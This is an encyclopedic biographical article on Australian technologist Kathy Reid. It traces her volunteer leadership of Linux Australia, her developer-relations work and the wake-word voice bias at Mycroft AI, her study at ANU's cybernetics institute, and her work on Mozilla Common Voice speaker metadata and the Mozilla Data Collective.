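# Kathy Reid: career and research in open-source voice technology

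## Early career at Deakin University and in Linux Australia

Kathy Reid is an Australian technologist who has worked in open-source software and voice technology. As of 2026, she works on speech and language data as an engineer at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, according to her speaker page for that year's Everything Open, an open-source conference. She defended a PhD on the documentation of speech datasets at the Australian National University (ANU) in January 2026.

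### Open source and speech recognition

Open-source software or data is released under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A programmer who finds a fault in an open-source program can read the code, fix the fault and share the fixed version without asking the original author.

Speech recognition automatically converts recorded speech into text, and a voice assistant cannot work without it. Suppose someone in a kitchen wants a ten-minute timer. The microphone runs all the time, but a small program checks the sound only for the wake word, the phrase that activates the assistant. After a match, the speech recogniser turns the next few seconds of audio into text. Another program works out the request from that text, and the assistant starts the timer and replies in a synthetic voice. A mistake in the text affects every later step. Developers train the recogniser on recordings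 paired with transcripts, and it is more likely to make mistakes if few speakers in those recordings sounded like the person using it.

The usual measure of those mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "please set a timer for ten minutes in the kitchen" and the recogniser returns "please set up a time for ten minutes in kitchen", it has added "up", replaced "timer" with "time" and dropped "the". That is three errors in ten words, a rate of 30%. The rate weights all errors equally, although losing "the" does no harm here and losing "timer" may leave the assistant unable to carry out the request.

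### Deakin and Geelong

Reid studied for a combined arts and science degree at Deakin University in Geelong, Victoria, from 1997 to 2005, according to the Australian National University. She studied Indonesian and security studies for the arts half and information systems for the science half, as she explained in *Nominating for President in 2018* (Reid, 2017), a post to fellow members of Linux Australia, the national open-source association. She then did an MBA in computing at Charles Sturt University between 2010 and 2015.

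At Deakin, Reid worked in web and application development and rose to Digital Platforms and Operations Manager. STEM Women's *Kathy Reid* profile lists the platforms she managed as WordPress, Drupal, Squiz Matrix and Atlassian Confluence. The list includes both open-source software (WordPress and Drupal) and proprietary software (Confluence). She was also technical lead on videoconferencing and digital signage projects. Her published biographies share most of their wording, so they count as one source, probably Reid herself.

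The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Kathy Reid* page calls this side of the job "operationalising". Even if a videoconferencing system works in a demonstration, lecturers can rely on it every morning only if somebody configures it, keeps it up to date and answers the phone when it fails. Reid raised similar concerns in a later argument about a membership database for Linux Australia. She asked whom she would call with a problem, how fast they had to respond, who would move the old records across and who would do the quarterly updates. Her questions appear in a reply by Russell Stuart (2016) in *Candidacy Support Statement*. He thought most of them were premature.

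In 2011 Reid also ran BarCampGeelong, Geelong's first "unconference", a meeting whose participants set the programme. She brought GovHack, a competition in which teams build projects using open government data, to the city in 2015 and 2016.

### Linux Australia

Alongside her paid work, Reid had a long volunteer career in Linux Australia. The organisation is named after the open-source operating system, but its remit widened long ago to open technology in general. Membership is free, and a council of seven volunteers runs the organisation. Much of its work is lending its legal status, bank accounts and insurance to conferences that other volunteers organise. Its flagship conference in Reid's time, linux.conf.au, moved to a different Australian or New Zealand city each year. Linux Australia's income is large for a volunteer body. It came to just over A$1 million in the year to September 2018,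 nearly all from conference registrations and sponsorship, according to the organisation's *Annual Report 2019* (2019).

In *Kathy Reid*, a post to the members' mailing list, Reid (2018) dated her involvement in Linux Australia to 2011. By 2018 she had served on the core organising teams for the 2012 conference in Ballarat and the 2016 conference in Geelong, and on the council for two years as secretary, one as vice president and two as president. Members first elected her in 2013. She sat out 2015, as she had said she would, and returned in 2016 as vice president on the organisation's first council with a majority of women.

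Her programme barely changed in that time. In *Candidate statement*, Reid (2013) was already telling members in November 2013 that the organisation should outsource more work, speak up more in the media and change its name, preferably to Open Source Australia. She developed the case in a white paper, "Inflection Point", in late 2015.

Members argued over the paper on the list in January 2016, in a thread also titled *Inflection Point*. When one asked how an organisation could pay some contributors without alienating unpaid ones, Reid (2016) answered that clear roles and transparent pay would help, and that with so few volunteers she saw no other viable way to advance. Stewart Smith (2016), a former president, was comfortable with paying people, provided the council used contractors rather than becoming an employer, but he saw no sense in giving up a name the public recognised. Lev Lafayette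 (2016), responding to an argument over holding the discussion in Google Docs, said that an organisation that promotes open-source tools ought to use them. Reid said later that the paper had started a discussion but not produced the consensus she wanted.

### The 2016 election

She put the question to voters at the end of that year by standing for election. Hugh Blemings, the sitting president, also stood, and the two presented their candidacies as a joint plan. In *Candidacy support statement*, Reid (2016) described the choice as "deliberately designed to elicit a mandate" and set out three paths.

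Reid wrote that if Linux Australia carried on as it was, its council would stay overloaded and its membership would age, until the organisation scaled back and its main events left to run independently. At the other extreme, it could become a commercial operation with paid leaders and staff, more expensive tickets and a company structure, but she did not want this. She argued for a middle option, in which the organisation would buy a proper membership system, pay contractors to do administrative and financial chores, and refresh its website. This would free the council, which she said was struggling to meet even its legal obligations, to work on governance and advocacy.

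In *Linux Australia elections*, a message to another user group, Clinton Roy (2016) wrote that Reid had a very ambitious plan to make the organisation bigger and better, while Blemings was more focused on keeping things running smoothly. Roy thought either candidate would do well, but he leaned towards getting the basics right and leaving ambitious work to subcommittees.

Donna Benjamin asked Reid where the money would come from. Reid (2016), in *Candidacy Support Statement*, replied that the organisation needed about A$30,000 a year to run and had made a profit in all but one of the previous six or seven years, almost entirely from event tickets. She saw little point in membership fees, because a thousand members paying A$20 each would bring in A$20,000, and the council would probably have to spend more than that to make them feel they were getting value.

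The sharper disagreement was about method. Anthony Towns (2016), in the same thread, accepted that paying people was sometimes right, but he would rather have applauded volunteers who built their own tools, as the 2017 conference team had done with its registration system. He also wondered why the council, with Reid as vice president, had not already taken her plan further, and said he could find no minutes since June. Stuart, favouring "evolution not revolution", wanted a cheap trial of the membership software alongside the old system, while Reid wanted to settle support arrangements first. Reid also won over Brent Wallis (2016), who had at first doubted the white paper but now thought most of its points self-evident and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had offered a concrete alternative.

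In *Linux Australia President's Report, 2016*, Blemings (2017) hoped that his first term would be his last and that members would vote for Reid, his opponent. He also described a hard year in which absences had left three or four office bearers with most of the work, and credited Reid and the secretary, Sae Ra Germaine, with keeping the organisation running. His account is good support for Reid's complaint about capacity because he had run the council. Reid became president at the annual meeting in Hobart in January 2017, according to an account of the conference by the software company Red Hat. The vote is harder to treat as a mandate for her plan, since Blemings had asked members to choose her.

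### Two years as president

The new council began by raising the budget for grants, sponsorship and donations from A$15,000 to A$50,000 in February 2017, according to Linux Australia's *Council face to face meeting* (2017). By August the year's grant money was gone, and the council had set aside about A$30,000 for a new membership database and website, as it told members in Linux Australia's *Rebranding, Membership platform, Grants budget, Pycon and other interesting updates* (2017).

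When Reid stood for re-election that December, she said the grants came to about A$35,000, which fits the budget. Recipients included a women's programme at a community workshop in Ballarat and a bioinformatics project. She wrote that the rebrand was almost complete, but that work on the website and the member database was behind schedule because the council's volunteers were spending tens of hours a week just keeping things running. One member objected to her saying that the new branding would be applied to those systems "if I'm re-elected", since any council would surely continue the work. Reid agreed that this was highly likely, though a new council would be free to decide otherwise.

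Linux Australia announced its rebrand at its annual meeting in January 2018, with a new logo but the same name. The previous month, Reid had listed the name as something still to review, four years after she first proposed changing it to Open Source Australia.

In 2018 Linux Australia also became an affiliate of the Open Source Initiative, the American non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source and approves licences that meet it. The Open Source Initiative's announcement (2017) is dated July 2017, but this must be a mistake, because the announcement refers to the initiative's twentieth anniversary and the initiative dates from 1998. The Open Source Initiative's *2018 Spring Face to Face Board Meeting Minutes* (2018) record an 11–0 board vote to admit Linux Australia. Reid presented the step as a way to work on common interests and have more influence abroad.

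The membership system took longest. In July 2018 the council was only about to engage a contractor, Agileware, after what Reid called "several months (years?)" of planning, according to an update from Linux Australia (2018). In August, Agileware offered to build the voting module for A$12,000 to A$15,000, much less than it had first quoted, but with less room for changes and possibly less testing. The minutes in Linux Australia's *Council Agenda Thursday 16 August 2018* (2018) show that Reid proposed going ahead because the price now fitted the budget.

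The system went live that December, a month before she left office. Reid acknowledged "minor teething problems" in the annual report. Stuart, by then treasurer, put the cost of replacing the website at about A$30,000. The system used CiviCRM on WordPress, both open source, which partly addressed the complaint about proprietary tools.

It is unclear whether this revived the membership. In 2016 the council asked about 3,000 people on its books to reconfirm their membership, and 1,026 did. The new system listed 3,479 members in January 2019, but expiry dates had only just been introduced and the next was at the end of September, so the total is a poor measure of how many were active. Grants also fell back in Reid's second year, which Stuart attributed to a lack of applications.

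The plan to lighten the council's routine load achieved the least. Contractors did the design and software work, but nobody had taken on social media by the time Reid wrote her last report, although she had made it a high priority for outsourcing in Linux Australia's April update (2018). In that last report, she said that capacity was still a problem and that improving the organisation's diversity was more than the council could manage. She also wrote that the behaviour of a very small minority of members continued to disappoint her. In 2013, she had named conduct at odds with the organisation's values as the downside of council work.

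Reid said she left the presidency because she had won a place on a new master's programme at ANU and did not want other large responsibilities alongside it. She had also been working for Mycroft AI, an open-source voice assistant company, while she was president. Germaine succeeded her in January 2019.

### Communities as systems

Reid returned to linux.conf.au as a keynote speaker in 2022 to talk about communities, the kind of organisation she had spent those years trying to keep going. The abstract in linux.conf.au's *Keynote* (2021) begins by describing computer systems, whose parts connect, cooperate or compete, run under tight or loose control, and end up as electronic waste. Reid proposed to examine communities in the same way, asking how the people in them connect, why some belong and others do not, what roles they fill, and what goes in and comes out.

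The approach also covers how to end a community, which volunteer groups seldom plan for. Her 2016 warning to Linux Australia can be read as describing such an ending, in which few new members join, older ones drift away, an overloaded council drops activities, and eventually the events that fund the organisation leave too.

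## Mycroft AI and the move to the Australian National University

Reid joined Mycroft AI in September 2017, while she was president of Linux Australia. The company was a startup in Kansas City that sold an open-source rival to Amazon's Echo. Its first speaker, the Mark 1, cost US$179.99 at the time, and owners could build on its software and hardware, as LeVota reported in *Mycroft reveals newest open source AI product* (2017). People could instead run the software on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

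The company also promoted itself on privacy. Mycroft AI wrote in *Yes, humans listen to smart speaker recordings. Can it be done right?* that users of other assistants had to search through the settings to keep their recordings out of training data. Mycroft kept recordings only from users who had opted in.

Much of what the assistant could do came from Skills, small add-on programs that each handled one kind of request, such as reading out the weather. Volunteers wrote many of them. Kris Gesling, Reid's successor, said in Mycroft AI's *A Day in the Life* that the company would not have got where it was without these volunteers.

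### Where Mycroft transcribed speech

In 2017 and 2018, the speaker listened for the wake word itself, then sent the spoken request to Mycroft's servers, which passed it to Google for transcription. The text came back to the device, which ran the Skill. Given the privacy promise, a buyer might have assumed that all of this happened on the device.

Steve Penrod, the chief technology officer, wrote in early 2018 that Google's service was more than 90% accurate when Mycroft chose it, compared with 70–80% for the alternatives (*Why we're moving to DeepSpeech on March 31*). The arrangement was not secret. The Mycroft team had mentioned cloud processing in a 2015 pitch on Ubuntu's website, and a developer connecting Mycroft to the Linux desktop KDE proposed a notice about it in August 2017 (Aiix, *Add Disclaimer Message*, 2017).

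To protect users' privacy, Mycroft sent everyone's requests to Google under the single name "MycroftAI", so Google could not easily tell whether 30,000 requests came from ten people or 30,000. The requests themselves could still identify users. The company acknowledged that anyone who said their own name in a request would reveal who they were, and a person's voice can also identify them.

Penrod announced that Mycroft would switch on 31 March 2018 to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, whose word error rate had fallen from about 15% to 10% in a few months. Speech recognition would still have stayed on Mycroft's servers. On an ordinary processor, DeepSpeech needed 1.4 seconds to process each second of speech, and the Mark 1 had no graphics chip to speed it up.

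Mycroft did not make the switch by that date. When a user asked why transcription was still nearly perfect, Reid replied that people could choose DeepSpeech but it was not yet accurate enough to be the default. Google was still the default after she left, as a staff member told a student in *Some questions adressing the technical function of Mycroft*, a forum thread from about 2019.

### Developer relations

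As Director of Developer Relations, Reid looked after the people who wrote Skills and ran the software. She gave the fullest account of the job in an interview on the company's blog shortly before she left (Mycroft AI's *A Day in the Life*). The interview is better evidence of what she did than of how well it worked.

By then Mycroft had more than 25,000 users and about 20,000 registered devices, spread over every time zone. Giving each user ten minutes of help a year would have taken more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person. The company was also small, with a peak of 13 people between 2020 and 2023, according to a later chief executive. Reid therefore tried to give support on what she called a "one to many" basis, through documentation, videos and tutorials. Thousands of people used the technical documentation each month, and she found it hard to keep up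 to date because the software changed so quickly.

She also created the process for checking Skills. In the forum thread *3rd party skill development*, a community member asked her for a place to test Skills before submitting them, because authors hesitated to offer code that nobody else had tried.

Mycroft AI's *Skills Acceptance Process* describes a later version of the process. After an author submitted a Skill, software tested it automatically. A team of experienced volunteers and staff then checked that the code was stable and secure, the description accurate, and the Skill easy to use. A staff member looked for offensive content before the company released the Skill and, in some cases, promoted it. If a Skill needed equipment or services the team lacked, the team asked for a volunteer who had them.

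Most of the Skills that volunteers wrote never reached Mycroft's official marketplace. At the end of 2021, three years after Reid left, a volunteer called andlo (2021) searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 895 Skills by 454 authors. Only 67 of these Skills had approval for the marketplace. The list included old and broken Skills, and some authors may never have applied, so the gap does not show that the approval process was too strict.

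Reid also wrote a framework for measuring the health of the developer community, using numbers and qualitative evidence, so that the company could step in when something went wrong. She did not say in the interview what the measurements showed. As a moderator, she decided when to steer a conversation elsewhere, when to be blunt and when to remove something, though she said the team rarely had to intervene.

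### The wake word

The assistant often did not wake when Reid herself spoke to it. Years later, in the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight*, she blamed this on training data from men with deeper voices and a particular accent.

Users had the same trouble. A user posting as aussieW could usually wake Mycroft, but their wife and daughter found it nearly impossible, though both could easily wake a Google kit. Replying for the company, Reid said that Mycroft was less mature than its big competitors and was collecting recordings of the wake word to train a better detector.

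The evidence about the recordings is better than the forum complaints, which cannot establish how common a fault is. In February 2018 Mycroft asked volunteers to listen to samples and mark which ones contained "Hey, Mycroft". One volunteer did not hear a woman until sample 293. If women had made even 1% of the recordings, a run of 292 without one would occur only about one time in twenty. This calculation assumes that the samples came in random order and from many different speakers, which may not be true. The company did not dispute the point. It replied in *We Need Help with Precise Sample Tagging! Please Help!*, a thread started by Montgomery (2018), that the data was "heavily skewed toward adult men".

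The timing slightly complicates Reid's explanation. When she joined, Mycroft detected its wake word with PocketSphinx, an older program designed to recognise the phrase as words. The company introduced its own detector, Precise, that November and later made it the default. Precise is a neural network that learns the sound of the phrase from recordings. These came from just over 2,000 users who had opted in, according to Mycroft AI's *Help us improve Wake Word precision*. The recordings can explain Precise's failures but not PocketSphinx's, and Reid did not say which program had failed to respond to her. Precise may even have worked better for women than PocketSphinx did. After the updates of early 2018, aussieW reported a huge improvement at home, and another user's wife went from succeeding about one time in ten to five times in ten.

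The gap was still there in 2019, when an employee admitted in Mycroft AI's *Hey Mycroft, Listen to Me!* that his wife could wake their speaker only half the time. He pointed out that even if she spoke to it as often as he did, she would contribute half as many recordings to the next round of training, so the detector would keep learning mostly from voices like his. Larger companies could buy data or collect it by default, which Mycroft's privacy rule prevented. He proposed recruiting more varied volunteers and letting people train a personal detector at home.

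There is less evidence for the other half of Reid's explanation, accent. In *Will not recognize kid voices*, a parent called Dan reported that two of his children could not wake the assistant. Gesling agreed that men had supplied more of the training data and that the detector had more trouble with higher voices, but he was impressed by how well it coped with accents from around the world. Neither he nor Reid gave failure rates for different accents. Wake-word detectors in general still have this weakness, and *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (2026) tests training methods meant to narrow the gaps between speakers of different sex, age and accent.

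### The end of Mycroft AI

Mycroft lasted four years after Reid left. Michael Lewis took over as chief executive in 2020. In early 2023, he told customers in Mycroft AI's *Update from the CEO* that he had laid off most of the staff the previous November, just after the company's second speaker, the Mark II, went into production. He wrote that two developers, a customer service agent and a lawyer remained, and that development would stop within the month without new investment.

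Customers who had ordered through the website would get their speakers, but many of the Mark II's crowdfunding backers would not, because the parts alone would have cost more than a million dollars. Lewis said he had put US$2.5 million of his own money into the company.

Management blamed the project's death on a "patent troll", a firm that makes money by suing over patents rather than selling products, Dobberstein reported in *Creator of Linux Virtual Assistant Blames 'Patent Troll' For Project's Death*. Lewis's message to backers gave the litigation most weight but also listed a hardware redesign, unexpectedly expensive moulds and the pandemic, according to a summary in the forum thread *Mycroft is winding down its operations*. One angry backer instead blamed bad decisions and money wasted on travel. A lawsuit could plausibly exhaust the funds of a firm that size, but the main account of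 the company's finances comes from Lewis, who was running it.

An employee of Neon AI, Mycroft AI's partner, told a backer posting as cb2 (2024) that Mycroft AI was formally dissolved in early 2024. The software survived because its licence let other people continue developing it. A volunteer project, OpenVoiceOS, already maintained a compatible version, and Neon AI took over the original code with that project's help. Lewis also said that every Mark II would keep working if Mycroft's servers shut down, so descriptions of Mycroft as a local assistant fit the Mark II better than the speaker Reid had supported.

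### The 3A Institute

Reid had left for ANU's 3A Institute, which was founded in 2017 and led by Genevieve Bell, formerly of the chipmaker Intel. The three As stood for autonomy, agency and assurance. Bell wanted to create a new branch of engineering for cyber-physical systems, in which software senses the physical world and acts on it, as in a driverless car.

In 2018, at the developer conference DDD Melbourne, Reid's friends Cameron Tudball and Sae Ra Germaine told her to apply for Bell's new master's programme. Germaine would soon succeed her at Linux Australia. Reid said in a 2026 State Library Victoria podcast that they dared her because she was sure she would not get in. She passed two rounds and went to an interview, and realised only afterwards that the institute had already chosen her. Bell rang about ten minutes later to tell her she needed to move to Canberra.

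The institute had planned to spend three years on research before teaching. Bell thought the world would have changed too much by then, so her staff started recruiting in 2018 and worked out the curriculum as they went, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020). They chose 16 students and gave them scholarships, with money from Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie.

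Classes ran from February to November 2019. The students learned programming, networking and basic hardware, and built their own systems. They also studied the history of technologies and practised asking what a system was for before trying to improve it. Each then did a final project with an outside partner in early 2020. The students recorded their reactions in video diaries and surveys, and staff changed the courses in response.

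A blogger who attended the opening warned in Higher Education Whisperer's *New Applied Science of Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) that people rarely try to invent a discipline while teaching it, and succeed even more rarely. He advised the institute to study earlier attempts. Half of the programme's students wanted to go on to a PhD. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* (2020), Reid graduated in an online ceremony in July 2020 and was one of five from her year who began the institute's new doctoral programme.

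### SenseBreast

Reid's best-known student project was SenseBreast, a prototype breast prosthesis with sensors inside, made for an assignment to connect the electronic world with the physical one. Bell singled it out from the students' work in *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute* (2019) and noted that the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, had covered it.

The electronics ran on a Raspberry Pi, and a Python program read the sensors. Reid began with a standard add-on board, then designed a custom one with the hardware engineer Jon Oxer. It measured movement, temperature, humidity, air pressure and gases, and had a connection for a heart-rate monitor.

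The casing was harder to make. Her first attempt, made of acrylic render and linen and held together with paper clips, was too uncomfortable to wear. For later versions she made a mould from a cast, filled it with slow-setting silicone, carved out a space for the electronics and added a layer to protect the wearer's skin.

The most useful result was a fault in the readings. The recorded temperature fell in the first five minutes after the device started. In *Building a sensing prosthetic with the Raspberry Pi*, Reid explained that the computer itself caused the drop because it worked hard while starting up and then cooled down. Anyone who saw only the graph might have concluded that the wearer was cooling. Reid concluded that data is partial and can mislead people who do not know how it was produced. She suggested that the device might one day help assess movement after surgery, but she described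 it as a very early prototype and reported no trials.

### Cybernetics at ANU

Bell later admitted that when she launched the programme, nobody knew what to call the new field. They settled on cybernetics, a name from the 1940s for the study of how systems steer themselves by responding to the results of their own actions. A thermostat does this when it measures the room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. Mycroft's wake-word problem was also a feedback loop, but each round of training could preserve the original error.

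ANU uses "cybernetics" broadly to cover people, technology and the environment together, and its *What is Cybernetics?* (2022) includes Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander understandings of complexity and of caring for Country. The institute turned its three As into questions about how far a machine should act alone, what limits people should set on it and how they can know it is safe. It later added three more themes: how people interact with a system, how they measure its success and whom it is meant to serve.

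The institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics in 2021, while Reid was working on her doctorate, and the university formally launched the school in November 2022.

Reid said the approach had taught her to look for the history behind a technical fault. She gave the example of a press conference where live captions turned "Canberrans", the people of Canberra, into "Ken Behrens", the name of a wildlife photographer. She explained that speech recognisers of the 1960s matched sounds to words by fixed rules, whereas later ones choose the most probable word. The photographer's name, she said, appeared more often in the training data than "Canberrans". She cited no counts for this, but a recogniser that favours familiar words could easily make such a mistake.

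## Work on open speech data at Mozilla and NVIDIA

Mycroft had lacked varied recordings to train its wake-word detector. Reid next worked on speech technology at Mozilla, which was trying to fix the same data shortage for everyone. In July 2017, Mozilla had started Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record and check speech for openly available datasets. These are collections of recordings, usually with transcripts, that developers use to train or test speech technology. Mozilla argued at the time that few companies offered good speech recognition partly because few could get enough of this data.

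### How Common Voice works

A volunteer reads a sentence aloud from the screen and submits the recording. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether the speech matches the text. Ardila, Branson and colleagues explained in *Common Voice* (2019) that two votes in favour make a recording valid and two against make it invalid, so no recording needs more than three listeners. Only valid recordings go into the official sets for training and testing recognisers, and each speaker appears in only one of those sets. Otherwise a recogniser could do well on the test because it had already learned the test speakers' voices.

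Speakers can also choose to add metadata about themselves, such as age, gender and accent. The project publishes new datasets about every three months. To add a language, its speakers translate the website and gather at least 5,000 sentences for people to read.

Those sentences have to be free of copyright. Reid told State Library Victoria that many came from old books for this reason, so volunteers read about tenements and buggy carts but never about computer chips. This is no longer the main limitation for English, because about 93% of the English sentences in the March 2026 release came from Wikipedia, which is more modern but still doesn't sound much like conversation.

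Common Voice now collects spontaneous speech as well. A volunteer answers a question in their own words, someone transcribes the answer, and someone checks the transcript. Mozilla Common Voice says this suits languages with little written text and people who mix languages. The first spontaneous datasets came out in September 2025, in 58 languages. The second release, that December, left out English because of quality problems and included no demographic metadata for any language.

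The first Common Voice dataset, released in November 2017, had 500 hours of English from about 20,000 people. Two years later, volunteers had recorded about 2,500 hours in 38 languages. The total passed 20,000 hours in April 2022 (Mozilla's *Common Voice dataset tops 20,000 hours*). In December 2025 it reached 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages (Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*, 2025). The June 2026 release added 598 hours and four languages (Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*).

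This is still small by commercial standards. OpenAI trained Whisper, the speech recogniser it released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio. But even a little data can help a language that has almost none. Ardila and colleagues retrained an English speech recogniser on other languages. For Slovenian, they had only 728 training recordings from three people, but starting from the English model cut the share of wrong characters from about 23% to 15%.

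The growth has also been uneven. Catalan and English each had more than 3,700 hours by March 2026. Pashto, spoken in Afghanistan and Pakistan, grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 in 2025, but volunteers had validated only about a third of that (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026). Reid credits the Pashto community's campaigning for the surge.

### Reid's roles

Reid came to Common Voice through Jofish Kaye, one of her doctoral advisers, who was working on it at the time. After starting her PhD in 2020, she worked on the project part-time as a voice data specialist, studying whose voices the datasets contained.

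She also worked for a time on the speech recognition team at the chipmaker NVIDIA, she told the ANU School of Cybernetics. A linux.conf.au profile for her 2022 keynote on communities lists voice work at both Mozilla and NVIDIA, so she had probably joined NVIDIA by then. NVIDIA was a partner in Mozilla's Common Voice project. The project's lead engineer said the partnership brought the people collecting data closer to the people using it, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Common Voice adds 16 new languages*.

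By April 2025 Reid was back at Common Voice as a contractor. In March 2026 she described herself as head of applied AI and machine learning at Mozilla Data Collective, a newer platform for sharing datasets. The dates and titles come mostly from her own interviews and profiles.

### Whose voices the datasets contain

From June 2022 Reid published notebooks, web pages that combine code with charts, on the metadata in each Common Voice release. Her collection *Mozilla Common Voice* contained 14 of them by June 2025. They break down each language's recordings by the speakers' age and gender, and show how many recordings volunteers have checked and how many each contributor made on average (*Mozilla Common Voice v17 dataset metadata coverage* (2024)). Developers can use the charts to spot a shortage of women's voices, like the one at Mycroft, before they train a model.

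Reid says that in most languages, most of the recordings come from younger people and from men, and she is particularly concerned about how few come from older women. The English figures are broadly consistent with this. In Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), men made 43% of the English recordings and women 18%, while almost all the rest came from people who gave no gender. People under 40 made 45%, and those aged 50 or over made 10%. But in 2022, Mozilla counted nine languages, including Marathi and Luganda, in which at least 45% of the gender labels were female.

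Catalan is the exception Reid talks about most. In the same release, people aged 50 or over made 52% of the Catalan recordings, and people in their sixties alone made 29%, according to the Catalan datasheet from Mozilla Common Voice. Reid says this is because the state suppressed the language for many years, younger people did not learn it, and recording it became part of the independence movement. That may be why older speakers volunteered, but the Catalan government and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center also recruited speakers for Common Voice through Project AINA, so the ages may partly reflect whom that campaign reached.

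She also says that Catalan has a much better gender balance, but among recordings whose speakers gave a gender, women made about 29% in both Catalan and English. Counting speakers instead of recordings might show a better balance, but the datasheet's figures for speakers don't add up.

Commenting on the mid-2024 release in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice 18 is here*, Reid noted that Catalan had only about 80 recordings per contributor, which suggested a wide range of voices. A forum member called bozden replied that one person had recorded more than 131,000 sentences. The average doesn't show this imbalance, and a recogniser using all of the data would be trained on far more recordings from that person than from a typical contributor.

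### "Which Spanish?"

Metadata can only describe differences that its format allows for. During her PhD, Reid had a job finding speech data for a large company that she has not named. A colleague gave her a list of languages that included Spanish. When she asked which variety of Spanish they wanted, the colleague seemed not to understand the question.

The list treated Spanish as uniform, although people speak it differently in Spain and Mexico, and many people in Miami mix it with English. A buyer could fill the order entirely with recordings from Spain. The resulting recogniser might do badly in Mexico, and a single accuracy figure for "Spanish" could hide the problem. Common Voice introduced "variants" in 2022 so that communities could label such differences within a language. The labels are useful for Catalan, for example, because they show that at least 52% of the recordings are in the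 central variety, spoken around Barcelona, and only about 1% are labelled Balearic.

Uyghur raised a similar problem with scripts. Its speakers live mostly in north-western China, and some write it in a Perso-Arabic script and others in Cyrillic. If the platform had accepted only one script, Mozilla would in effect have chosen between them. The team instead changed the software to accept both. In her lecture at the library (*Recording and transcript*, 2026), Reid said she would not call this neutral, because neutrality is also a political position. She described it as a choice to support as many of the language's speakers as possible.

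The change did not remove all such choices. Common Voice now labels transcripts that contain a script "not associated with the language", such as Latin letters in Kabardian, so someone still has to decide which scripts belong to which language. Speech that switches languages mid-sentence is even harder to fit into a format with one language per dataset. Reid's example is Sheng, a mix of Swahili and English spoken in Nairobi.

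### Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice releases most of its data under CC0, a licence that waives copyright so that anyone can use the data, including for profit. As AI companies grew, some of the communities that had contributed began to ask who was benefiting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (2026). Some still wanted their data to be fully open, while others wanted payment or a say in how people used it.

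Mozilla Data Collective is meant to serve both groups. Common Voice moved its downloads there in September 2025, and the platform formally launched that November. In May 2026 it became a separate British company, to which the Mozilla Foundation committed up to US$10 million.

An organisation that uploads a dataset chooses the licence, which can let anyone use the data or limit use to research or to projects in one region. The platform reviews each organisation and dataset, and rejects copyrighted material if the uploader lacks the rights. People who want the data must open an account and accept the terms. Uploaders can now also choose to approve each request themselves, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2026).

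Reid calls the download process "slow consent" because the site tries to make downloaders read the conditions before they agree. Whether the people in a recording consented to its use depends instead on how the uploader collected it and how well the platform checked.

Paid datasets launched on 30 July 2026, as Digital Humanities Now's *Resource* reported. The uploader sets the price and keeps all of it, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%, so a US$1,000 dataset costs US$1,050. The people who spoke or wrote the material get a share only if the uploader has arranged one. Pangeanic (2026), a language data company and one of the first sellers, wrote on 31 July that its profile was live but its first datasets were still in preparation.

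In March 2026 Reid reported that the platform had 16,000 users and 53,000 downloads. She also said it was discussing paid data with two major cultural institutions in the United States and a national one in Australia, but had signed no agreements. By May the platform had more than 600 datasets from over 190 organisations. Common Voice probably supplied more than half of those datasets, since its December 2025 releases alone contained 351.

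The platform's weak point is enforcement. Under Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service*, the data's owner licenses it directly to the downloader, so a small community may have to pursue a company that breaks the licence terms. At the launch, the platform's founder, E.M. Lewis-Jong, acknowledged that the means to enforce custom terms did not yet exist, according to Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025). By September 2026 the platform had access checks, a takedown process and users who reported misuse, but Lewis-Jong told Cullen (2026), in *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?*, that these could not rule out bad actors.

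The move also made Common Voice's terms harder to interpret. The English and Catalan datasheets list the CC0 licence but forbid users from re-hosting or re-sharing the data. The usual definition of open source allows anyone to share copies.

### Scraping and its alternatives

Reid objects to scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk, mainly because the people who made the material get nothing back. She says, for example, that AI developers have scraped Trove, the National Library of Australia's online collection, and that the institutions that curated and labelled the material get none of the benefit. She also says that library staff spend time keeping scrapers from overloading their websites.

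In a 2025 conference abstract, *Your datasets, under your control*, Reid also argued that developers have already harvested the web. She wrote that the synthetic data they use to supplement it is bland and can make models worse, while good datasets from a wider range of people go unused.

At the 2026 lecture, an audience member cited Audre Lorde's line about using the master's tools to dismantle the master's house and asked whether platforms like Reid's end up helping the companies they oppose. Reid answered "partially yes, and partially no". She said that training a large model takes so much data that smaller developers struggle to compete, and that sharing tools and the knowledge to use them could help. Charging for data, she added, would make the big companies pay for what they now take. She admitted the plan might not work but thought it better to try something.

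Her answer does not resolve much of the objection. A large company can afford licence fees more easily than a university lab can, so a market in data could strengthen the companies already ahead. Uploaders can refuse to deal with those companies, but that protects only data the companies cannot get elsewhere.

The best argument for open crawling is that it gives training data to developers who cannot run their own crawlers. Common Crawl, a non-profit, copies much of the web and gives the result away. Reid accepts that it offers an alternative to the big commercial models, but she thinks the people whose work it contains have a fair complaint. Many sites now block its crawler, which protects their owners but makes the collection less complete.

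### Provenance, regulation and foreign AI

Reid wants people who use AI to ask where its data came from, as they might ask a café about its coffee beans. They could ask who consented, what developers did to the data and who profited. She says such answers are currently much harder to get for popular chatbots than for coffee.

She doubts that companies will volunteer them. In March 2026, speaking for herself rather than Mozilla, she said Australia had dropped plans for stronger laws on the origins of training data, leaving only voluntary guardrails under which nobody could be held to account. She called this a missed opportunity. The European Union has gone further, and Lewis-Jong cites Article 53 of its AI Act as requiring companies to account for how they got their data.

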